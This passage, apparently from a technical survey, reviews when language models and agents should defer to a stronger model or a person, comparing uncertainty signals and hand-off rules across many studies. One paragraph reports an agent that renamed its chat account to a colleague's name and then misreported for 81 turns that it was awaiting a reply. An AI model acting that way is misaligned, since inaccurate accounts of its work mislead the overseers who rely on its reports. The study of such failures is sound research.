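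Rayan and Tewari give a consistent surrogate for each loss and test the rules on two tasks. In the first, the language model T5-small summarises news articles in at most 20 tokens, and the larger T5-base is the expert. The score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The second task is to find the shortest tour through 50 cities, an example of the travelling-salesman problem. A neural network starts the tour and Gurobi, an optimisation program, completes it. Getting one city from Gurobi takes about as much computation as getting a whole tour, so only one-time deferral makes sense for this task.

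They plot the loss against the number of deferred tokens and measure the area under the curve. The table shows how much each rule reduces that area compared with deferring at random. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over five runs of 100 test cases.

| Rule | News summaries | Tours |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 15.5% (1.5) | 100% (0) |
| Token-level, learned | 7.6% (0.9) | not applicable |
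| Token-level, from token probabilities | 5.5% (1.0) | not applicable |
| One-time, learned | 2.4% (4.0) | 11.5% (2.4) |
| Best whole-answer rule | 0.4% (3.5) | 6.2% (2.1) |

On summaries, the learned token-level rule achieved about half of the possible gain, while no whole-answer rule did noticeably better than chance. The one-time result for summaries is shaky because the spread is larger than the gain. An appendix gives 2.5% with a spread of only 0.8 for what seems to be the same experiment, which would make the gain fairly solid, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. On tours, one-time deferral beat the best whole-answer rule by more than twice the spread of either. (The two columns aren't comparable, because the loss for tours is measured against Gurobi's own solution, so a perfect rule removes all of it.)

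Allowing more hand-over positions did not always help. On summaries, the one-time rule did best with four allowed positions, and its gain fell to 1.2% with all 21. Neighbouring positions lead to almost the same result, so the extra choices mostly make the rule harder to learn.

Rayan and Tewari suggest that the token-level expert could be a person, but reviewers don't work one token at a time. A person could take over once and write the ending, but collecting the training data would take a lot of work. The method needs the expert's ending from every allowed handover position for each of 2,400 training articles. One of the four positions means never handing over, so each article needs three endings. That makes 7,200 endings, or 240 hours at two minutes each.

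The experiments also assume that the charge for the expert is proportional to the amount of text left to write, so taking over halfway costs half as much as writing everything. That may be reasonable when the expert is a program, but a person has to read and check the first half before writing the second.

### Making doubtful claims less specific

A claim is probably the smallest piece of text that a person can sensibly check. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, split long answers into claims. Their method, selective abstraction, is a form of partial abstention that makes doubtful claims vaguer and sends no claims to a reviewer.

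The model writes an answer, breaks it into short standalone claims and gives each a confidence score. For every claim that scores below a threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions. "Born on 24 July 1897" might become "born in July 1897", then "born in 1897", and finally nothing. The method keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold, and the model joins the results into a new text.

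To compare this with deleting claims, Goren and colleagues needed a measure of how much information survives. They ask how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

$$I=1-\frac{\log n}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of people (or other entities of the right type) in the database Wikidata, and $n$ is the number that fit the claim. Of about 12.4 million people, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28.

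They tested five models on 183 biography requests and 76 questions about other subjects, using an automated checker that searched Wikipedia for support. For each method, they plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information kept. On the biographies, the area under this curve was on average 21% smaller than with deletion, and on the questions it was 13% smaller. The advantage over a simpler method, which asks the model to rewrite each doubtful claim without a graded series, was only 7% and 8%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from treating claims one by one.

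The list of doubtful claims is the useful part for a hand-off rule. If 4 of an answer's 30 claims score poorly, a reviewer could check 4 sentences instead of a page. The model could give a vaguer date of birth if the user doesn't need the exact one, but a doubtful ibuprofen dose should go to a person, because "take some ibuprofen" doesn't tell the user how much to take. Goren and colleagues did not test this combination of vaguer claims and human review. It would also share their method's main weakness, which is that a false claim with a high confidence score passes through unchanged.

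### Stopping an answer partway

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that scores an answer while the model is still writing it. The monitor uses attention maps, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it produces a new one. When the score falls below a threshold, the system stops and delivers only the text before the suspect part. This too is abstention, because nobody completes the answer, but a hand-off could begin at the same point.

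In one test, Llama-2-13B answered questions from supplied passages. Setting the monitor's threshold to deliver 90% of the text on average reduced the share of hallucinated (unsupported) content by more than 43%. The user received 73% of the answers in full, which implies that the others stopped on average about 63% of the way through. The monitor gave a better trade-off than token probabilities in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, and it added 6–8% to generation time on Llama-2-13B. The measures of delivered and hallucinated content count all text equally, so they don't show how often an answer broke off just before the part the user needed.

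Shaikh's method, Bayesian self-escalation, also works during generation, but it passes the case to a stronger model and weighs the cost of doing so. The system keeps a running estimate $p_t$ of the probability that the finished answer will be right. It starts from the model's usual success rate, $p_0$, and updates the estimate after every token:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\log\frac{f_1(e_s)}{f_0(e_s)}$$

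Here $e_s$ is a signal from token $s$, such as how spread out the token probabilities were. The function $f_1$ gives how often that signal occurs in right answers, and $f_0$ gives how often it occurs in wrong ones. Developers estimate both from past answers. If the usual success rate is 0.6 and the first signal is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the odds of success halve from 1.5 to 0.75, and the estimated chance of success falls to 0.43. The sum treats tokens as independent evidence, which they aren't, so Shaikh recommends a trained and calibrated predictor for real systems.

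The simplest stopping rule compares deferring now with letting the model finish. The system defers when

$$p_t<q-\frac{R}{C}+\frac{(T-t)\,k}{C}$$

where $k$ is the cost of each further token, $T$ is the length of the full answer, and $R$ is the cost of deferring. The first two terms are the expected-cost threshold for a classifier. The last term raises the threshold early on, when most of the answer still has to be paid for.

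This rule defers too early because it ignores the evidence that later tokens will provide. In Shaikh's simulation, an answer has 40 tokens, the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one is right 90% of the time. The penalty is 1 for an error, 0.15 for deferring and 0.002 for each token. The threshold starts at 0.83, well above the small model's usual success rate, so the rule defers 62% of cases after a single token.

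A better rule comes from working backwards from the last token, where the system takes the lower-cost option. At each earlier token, it compares the cost of deferring now with the cost of generating one more token and making the best choices from then on. In the simulation, the resulting threshold rises slowly from 0.02 to 0.08, then jumps to 0.75 at the last token. The system therefore abandons an answer early only when failure is almost certain.

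| Simulated rule | Accuracy | Computing and deferral cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Simple stopping rule | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Judging the finished answer | 95.9% | 0.140 |
| Constant threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Threshold found by working backwards | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The more elaborate calculation did barely better than a well-chosen constant, though the calculation needed no tuning. Bad signals reduced accuracy much more than using a constant did. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing answers the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system deferred less often even though it should have deferred more.

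The real-model test used Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of them and the large one 80.9%. The large model solved only 54 of the small model's 97 failures, so even deferring exactly those failures would solve only 83.3% of the tasks. The running estimate was barely better than chance at first, with an AUROC of 0.51, and rose to 0.76 by the end.

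With a constant threshold, the system deferred 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and reached 74.7% accuracy. Judging finished answers took 43% more tokens to reach about the same accuracy. Shaikh reports that early stopping used no more computation than the small model alone, but this counts tokens from both models equally. Each token from the larger model takes more than four times as much arithmetic, so the actual computation was higher. The large model also solved each task from scratch, so the test didn't cover handing over partial work.

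If a person receives the case, $k$ is tiny compared with $R$, so stopping a short answer early saves almost nothing. Waiting for the full answer also gives the rule its best estimate.

### Pausing an agent

When the model is an agent, each further step carries more risk and can take minutes. Steps can change files or send messages, and some can't be undone. Stopping partway to hand off can therefore be worthwhile even if the recipient is a person.

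The hand-over can be short. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), when a faster agent starts repeating itself, a language model takes over, chooses two actions and returns control. The system doesn't check whether the agent has recovered, but the language model steps back in if the agent gets stuck again. This works for a model that is always available, but a person would probably spend longer working out what the agent was doing than choosing the two actions.

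In a more common arrangement, a person approves or corrects an agent's decisions at key points. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) argues that this makes oversight short-sighted, because the reviewer can't see what a decision will lead to. For example, a reviewer might approve a flight that looks fine on its own without seeing that its tight connection limits every later part of the trip.

Handoffs are even harder to time when errors spread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. A rule that calls a reviewer only when trouble is obvious would therefore do so long after the run had gone wrong.

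In one of their examples, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report could look reasonable on its own, so a reviewer asked to approve turn 60 would have to go back to the renaming to find the problem.

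In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. This suggests that a hand-off rule should apply when an agent's observations conflict with its beliefs, as well as when it has low confidence in its next step. Reviewing the plan would also help, but only with some failures, because 34 faults arose during execution, compared with 13 during task setup and 24 while an agent was choosing a plan or its next move.

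Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to annotate the runs, so the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate. They also examined only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain many early mistakes and ignored contradictions, and a rule that paused at all of them could overwhelm its reviewers.

### Picking up half-finished work

The later an agent hands over, the more its reviewer has to read. Suppose a report takes a person an hour to write from scratch. An agent stops halfway, leaving 30 minutes of writing, but the reviewer needs 40 minutes to understand and check what is already there. Finishing the report would then take 70 minutes, which is longer than starting again.

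KC and Budathoki (2026) measured this extra work with models as the recipients in *Handoff Debt*. They interrupted coding agents at 181 points in 75 tasks and had other agents continue from the unfinished code. Some successors received only the code, while others also received the full record of the first agent's work, a summary, or structured notes. The extra context reduced the median number of actions by 20–59% and the amount of text the successor processed by 42–63%. It had a smaller and less consistent effect on how many tasks the successors solved.

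Good notes don't guarantee that the work will continue well, though. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) found that the models best at recovering earlier evidence were not always best at continuing the work. The full record may also be less useful to people than to models, because people read much more slowly.

People may seldom need to take over a task from an agent. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants to recall the most serious difficulty in each of their agent tasks. They recorded one in 588 tasks, and human help got 76% of these moving again. People added context or clarified requirements in 35.2% of the 588 tasks, diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%, and took over the work in only 0.7%, or about four tasks. These are recollections, and they don't show whether taking over would have worked better, but they suggest that an agent should often ask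 a person for help and then continue the task itself.

*LHAW* (2026) lists three drawbacks to even asking a person a question: it interrupts their work, makes the agent wait, and erodes their trust if the agent asks too often. Checking an assistant's output is also tiring. *Dr. Claw* (2026) cites studies of programmers in which reading, confirming and revising that output reduced their fluency and confidence and increased their mental load.

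Little direct evidence shows how well people resume an agent's work. *Omo* (2026) proposes a study in which participants would leave several small projects and return after a short break and again the next day. While they were away, an agent would have asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected. A return would count as correct only if the person could state the original goal, explain what had changed and give a suitable next instruction. The study had not taken place when the paper appeared.

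## Measuring how likely the model is to be wrong

A hand-off rule needs an estimate of $p$, the chance that the model is right, no matter where in an answer the rule acts. Nobody can observe $p$ for a single case, so developers rely on signals that tend to differ between right and wrong answers.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the interface | None | Depends on the answer's length |
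| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | Too high on hard questions |
| Agreement among answers | Text only | Several complete answers | Misses repeated mistakes |
| Length of reasoning | A token count | None | Varies greatly between tasks |
| Classifier on activations | The model's internals | Very little once trained | Needs many labelled answers |
| Learned combination | Whatever its inputs need | Little beyond its inputs | Gains may vanish on new data |

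AUROC depends heavily on the questions asked, so figures from different studies aren't directly comparable.

### Token probabilities

The signal that needs the least extra computation uses probabilities the model already computes. The closest equivalent of Chow's rule multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and defers when the product is low. But every extra token lowers the product. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, and sixty tokens at 0.99 each multiply to 0.55. The longer answer therefore has the lower product, even though the model gave each of its tokens a higher probability.

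Averaging the log-probabilities removes this penalty, but it can hide a single uncertain token. Suppose a reply has forty tokens with probability 0.99 and one, the number in a drug dose, with probability 0.30. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.96, so the reply scores better than the ten-token answer, even though the model is unsure of the token that matters most.

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, found both problems in FLAN-T5, an early family of instruction-tuned models. When the models translated French into English, the product deferred too many long outputs and the average deferred too many short ones. (Length did carry some information, because the longest translations often repeated themselves.)

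Their alternative was to use quantiles, which involves sorting an answer's token probabilities and taking the value at a fixed position, such as the lowest or the one 40% of the way up (the 0.4 quantile). The lowest value would catch the doubtful dose. But no single quantile worked on every task when FLAN-T5 Base deferred to FLAN-T5 Large. On TriviaQA, the area under the deferral curve was 13% smaller than with random deferral when using the lowest value, and 5% larger when using the 0.4 quantile. On questions in Swahili, it was 7% larger than with random deferral when using the lowest value, and 9% smaller when using the 0.4 quantile.

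Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on many quantiles, the product and the average together. It beat random deferral by 15% on TriviaQA and was the most consistent method, but on Indonesian questions it gained only 2%, while the plain product gained 7%. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the network was trained to predict whether the large model is right and the small one is wrong. Charusaie and Samadi showed that this marking rule can fail.

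Later work addresses reasoning models, which write out a long trace of their working before they answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracks uncertainty along the whole trace instead of reducing it to one number. The shape of this uncertainty curve strongly predicted whether answers to math and logic problems were right, although the curves for right and wrong answers overlapped.

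The probability a model gives its final answer may be misleading when the model reasons first. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which changes a model's behaviour but not its weights. In a formula combining six signals for the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability counted towards correctness with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Althoubi's explanation is that the reasoning trace has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability only measures how firmly the answer was settled. The reversal is limited evidence, because each signal's coefficient in the formula depends on the other five signals. It also didn't occur in the 32-billion-parameter model, where the coefficient was negative in both modes.

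### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works through any interface. In a variant called P(True), the developer asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score, which requires access to token probabilities.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions, and overconfident on hard logic problems.

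To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess when a person of a given age and sex would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the true chance from US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%.

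This pattern is particularly bad for deferral because the hard cases are the ones that most need to go to a person. Subtracting nine points from every stated figure would correct the overall average but leave the model far too confident on those cases.

Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on the lifespan questions. Their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models. The chat models also gave round numbers 91% of the time, so many of their answers would tie.

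According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the confidence a model states mostly reflects how firmly it has settled on its answer. This may explain overconfidence, since a model can settle firmly on a wrong answer.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so asking the same question several times can produce different answers. Self-consistency is the share of those answers that match the most common one. It is easy to compute for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but free-text answers first need to be grouped by meaning.

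Semantic entropy does this grouping. A second model checks whether each pair of answers implies each other, and the method puts those that do in the same group. It then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

$$H=-\sum_{g}P(g)\log P(g)$$

where $P(g)$ is the share of answers, or of their total probability, in group $g$. Suppose ten answers about Australia's capital include six versions of "Canberra", three of "Sydney" and one of "Melbourne". The entropy is then 0.90, using natural logarithms. If all ten mean "Canberra", it is 0, however differently they are worded. This solves the ibuprofen problem, in which many acceptable wordings made a good answer look improbable.

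The main drawback is the compute needed to generate the extra answers, especially with reasoning models, which write a full trace for each. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the extra samples help, using three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. It also tested the average of agreement and stated confidence. The table shows AUROC.

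| Signal | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 answers | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, 2 answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, 8 answers | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence over two answers predicted errors better than using either signal alone over eight. This makes sense because two answers can only agree or disagree, and stated confidence ranks the cases within each group. If the model hands off to a person, a second answer is almost certainly worth generating. Results varied by subject. On law questions, stated confidence from one answer had an AUROC of only 0.574, and combining both signals over two answers raised it to just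 0.654.

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions limit how well any signal can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Althoubi estimates that 53% of Gemma-3-12B's right answers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, were guesses. If so, no signal taken from the model's own output could exceed an AUROC of about 0.735, and the 0.605 that agreement achieved is not as poor as it looks.

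### The length of the reasoning

Reasoning models tend to write more on questions they get wrong. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) turns this into a simple hand-off rule that sends a question to a person if the model's output exceeds a set number of tokens.

Zellinger and Thomson tested handing over the questions with the longest outputs, using 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Qwen3-235B had an error rate of about 3%. When it handed over the 7.5% of questions with the longest outputs, the error rate on the rest fell to about 1%, because those 38 questions contained roughly ten of its 14 errors. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 6% to 3% when it handed over 20% of questions, and most of that drop came from the first 7.5%. OpenAI's o3 did not improve. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's proprietary tuning of the reasoning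 process weakened the link between output length and difficulty.

The study had no human participants. It assumes an expert who answers every question instantly and perfectly, so it shows only that, for some models, length can be used to find errors.

The "fail fast" part puts a quicker model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model, DeepSeek R1. Depending on its P(True) score, Llama answers the question, passes it to DeepSeek or sends it straight to the person. When Llama handled 60% of the questions without DeepSeek, the system was 37% faster and 46% cheaper, but average accuracy on the questions it kept fell from 96% to 91%, so the error rate more than doubled. It also saved less time than expected, because Llama handled the easy questions and the slow ones still went to DeepSeek. For a system that hands cases to people, saving half a minute of computing is probably not worth so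 many extra errors.

Length works much better on some tasks than others. In Althoubi's tests of eight models, its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. It also lost more accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks than almost any other signal did. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, but the lengths overlapped so much that length alone was a poor guide to whether an individual answer was right.

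Some signals that look more sophisticated work only because they track length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. After Althoubi removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

### Classifiers trained on internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict errors from them. A linear probe has a particularly simple form:

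$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ contains the activations at token $i$, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe runs while the model writes and adds almost no computation, but most commercial interfaces don't give access to activations.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude, with access to web search, checked each name, date and citation and labelled it as supported or not. The probe then scored every token, and each item's score was the highest among its tokens.

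Linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, and a version that also slightly adjusted the language model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long text, reached 0.71. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but not the reverse. Because the probes flag particular items, they suit claim-by-claim review.

The labels contain many errors. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 false facts in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The process also counted an item as invented if the search didn't find enough evidence for it, so a probe may learn to flag facts that are true but obscure. The probe also wouldn't flag a letter that has every name and date correct but leaves out a warning.

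Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, combined activations with stated confidence in a system for reading reports of spinal scans. For each of three conditions at six levels of the spine, a 13-billion-parameter model stated the probability that the condition was present and gave the best reason for and against. A separate classifier estimated the same probability from the model's activations. The system could use either probability or their average to choose which cases to defer, starting with those closest to 0.5. Strong and colleagues call this guided deferral, because the person who receives a case also gets the model's reasons.

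Average accuracy over all deferral rates was 0.997 with the activation classifier and 0.988 with the stated probability. Both figures are high partly because about 95% of the labels were negative, so a program that always answered "absent" would be right about 95% of the time. Still, the classifier left about a quarter as many errors as the stated probability did.

This study also included a pilot in which 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, judged the 30 most uncertain of the 540 test cases. Participants first answered each case alone, and saw the model's prediction and reasons only if they disagreed with it. They could then change their answer. Every participant became more accurate with this guidance, and their average accuracy was then higher than the model's. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right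 than when it was wrong.

The pilot doesn't show how much the reasons helped, because participants also learned that the model disagreed with them. A comparison group that saw only the prediction would have separated the two effects. Participants also got no second look at cases where they and the model made the same mistake.

### Learned combinations

If signals miss different errors, combining them should help. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested this on content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post falls into a category such as violence. They restricted its answer to one of four tokens:

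| Token | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No |
| 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Inconclusive: the evidence is missing or unclear |
| 3 | Inconclusive: the policy doesn't settle the case |

One-token answers avoid length bias. They can also show why the model is unsure, so a system could send a blurred video to a senior reviewer and an unclear rule to the team that writes the policy.

The combination uses three kinds of input. The first describes the probabilities of the answer tokens, including the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and their entropy. The second is the model's stated confidence, and the third is a set of flags for the two "inconclusive" answers. Bachar and colleagues also built a fourth kind from the tokens of step-by-step reasoning, but left it out of their results because asking for reasoning inflated confidence and made calibration worse.

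A ridge regression then predicts whether the model's answer is right. It gives each input a weight and adds them up, choosing the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(z_i-w^{\top}f(x_i)-b\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the answer to case $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $f(x_i)$ contains the inputs. The last term penalises large weights, which would otherwise become unstable because several of the inputs measure nearly the same thing. A final step converts the result into a probability.

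The table compares the AUROC of the combination with that of the best token-probability signal for four of the nine models tested.

| Model | Texts, best single signal | Texts, combination | Videos, best single signal | Videos, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
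| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

On texts, the combination was better for every model Bachar and colleagues tested, though sometimes only slightly. Results on videos were mixed, and each video test set contained only 45 errors, so small differences mean little.

Bachar and colleagues also compared costs. If $M$ is the number of missed errors, $D$ the number caught by sending a case to review, and $U$ the number of unnecessary reviews, their formula is

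$$C=c_{\text{mis}}M+(c_{\text{rev}}-c_{\text{mis}})D+c_{\text{rev}}U$$

with the cost of a review, $c_{\text{rev}}$, set at about 0.64 of the cost of an error, $c_{\text{mis}}$. For GPT-4o-mini on texts, they report a cost of $38 for the combination, $132 for the best single signal and $127 for trusting every answer.

These figures overstate the saving because the formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, once by leaving the error out of $M$ and again by subtracting its cost in $D$. The published accuracy scores imply that the combination sent 148 of 900 cases to review and caught 105 of the 150 errors, while the single signal sent 331 and caught 117. If a missed error costs 1 and a review costs 0.64, the total cost is about 140 for the combination, 245 for the single signal and 150 for no review. The combination is still much better than the single signal, since it caught almost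 as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But it saves about 7% compared with trusting every answer, not the 70% that the published figures suggest.

For most models, removing the token probabilities caused the largest increase in costs on texts. Removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5–15%. So all three families seem to contribute, at least on data like the training data.

Such gains are much less certain to carry over to new data. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on one mathematics benchmark and applied it to four others, where on average it did no better than agreement alone. A combination fitted on Gemma models and applied to Olmo models had an ECE of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo. A team that wants a learned combination will therefore probably need to grade its own model's answers on its own cases, and to do so again when either changes.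 Averaging agreement with stated confidence, as Del and colleagues did, needs no training, though the team still has to choose a threshold that suits the model.

### How training and reasoning change the signals

A base model, trained only to predict text, can be well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, this confidence closely matched their accuracy.

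Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right only 60% of the time on such questions. Moving some probability away from its favourite answers would lower the loss, and training tends to find such easy improvements. To make this adjustment, however, the model has to be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. (Nakkiran and colleagues prove one link in this argument and only weaker versions of the others.)

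Step-by-step reasoning violates that condition, since the model may not be able to predict its answer before working through the problem. Instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning also breaks the argument, because the model is no longer trained only to predict text. In the experiments, both made calibration unreliable, as the theory predicted.

Reinforcement learning often rewards only right answers, which does not encourage the model to vary its answers when it is unsure. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes an extra reward for right answers that agree with the model's other samples and for wrong answers that disagree with them. *CALIBER* (2026) instead trains models to state their confidence twice. Before reasoning, they estimate whether they can solve the question, and afterward they estimate whether their particular answer is right. CALIBER improved calibration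 with little loss of accuracy, but both methods require retraining the model.

Whether reasoning improves calibration depends on which signal a team uses. In tests on models that process both images and text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually made token probabilities less well calibrated. For one model on visual mathematics problems, their ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 comparisons. Token probability was the best-calibrated signal in 13 of the 16 without reasoning, while agreement was the best-calibrated signal with it.

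Results for stated confidence conflict. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that giving small models more room to reason could raise their confidence faster than their accuracy, though the strength of the evidence varies with model size. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated before and after solving each problem. Confidence stated afterwards was often better, but on logic problems Claude's ECE worsened from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

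Reasoning models may do well on the lifespan questions because working through them means working out a probability, whereas on a logic problem a long but faulty argument can make a wrong answer look well supported. Either way, switching reasoning on or off changes what a signal means, so a threshold set in one mode should be tested before it is used in the other.

### Mistakes that the model repeats

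Agreement and semantic entropy depend only on how much the sampled answers differ. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all fifteen samples, agreement is 100% and entropy is 0, just as when it gives the same correct answer every time. No threshold can separate these two cases, and drawing more samples doesn't help if they all repeat the mistake.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled fifteen extra answers to each question and separated errors the model repeated every time from those that varied. The AUROC figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

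| Signal | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| Same probe plus one on a second model | 0.941 | 0.866 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. The falls in the other rows are more informative because those signals don't measure disagreement. A model that always gives the same answer usually also assigns it a high probability and tends to endorse it when asked.

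Ganesh and Shokri (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Hallucinations* by varying the prompts. They found that existing detection techniques measure whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct.

Better models don't necessarily reduce this problem. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a growing share of the total.

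Reasoning has a similar effect. When it was switched on, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons. For Qwen3-32B on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the rate rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models more accurate. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems they got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. A hand-off rule for a reasoning model therefore has fewer errors to catch, but agreement among the model's answers is less useful for catching them.

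A second model can help because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's activations. The last row of the table shows the results. A larger second model from a different family worked best. The method needs access to the second model's internals, but not necessarily to the first model's. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best setting did not use the smaller model's activations.

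Two models can still make the same mistake, especially if both learned it from the same source. If an outdated dosing guideline appears all over the web, both may repeat the old dose with high confidence, and none of these signals would send the case to a person.

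## Signs that a person is needed even when the model is confident

The signals in the previous section all estimate how likely the model is to be wrong, but some cases need a person even when the model is right. Suppose an assistant correctly works out that a customer is due a refund of £8,000, and company rules require a manager's approval for anything above £5,000. The case should go to the manager even if the chance that the model is right is 0.99.

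A hand-off rule therefore needs extra conditions alongside the expected-cost threshold. Let each check $g_i$ return 1 when one particular reason for a hand-off applies. The system then hands off when

$$g_1(x)=1\;\text{ or }\;\dots\;\text{ or }\;g_n(x)=1\;\text{ or }\;p<q-\frac{R}{C}$$

Every check can produce false alarms and misses.

| Reason for a hand-off | What a system can observe | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
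|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or contradictory instructions | Empty required fields, statements that conflict | A gap the agent could have filled by looking further | A plausible guess hides the gap |
| Information only the user or organisation holds | A search that finds nothing | The answer was in a file the agent didn't open | A common default looks like the answer |
| Irreversible action | The type of tool call | Deleting a temporary file | A routine-looking call with permanent effects |
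| Case outside the written policy | No rule matches | A routine request in unusual words | A rule matches the words but not the situation |
| Authority or consent | Amounts, permissions, a record of approval | The user approved in unexpected words | The user approved something slightly different |
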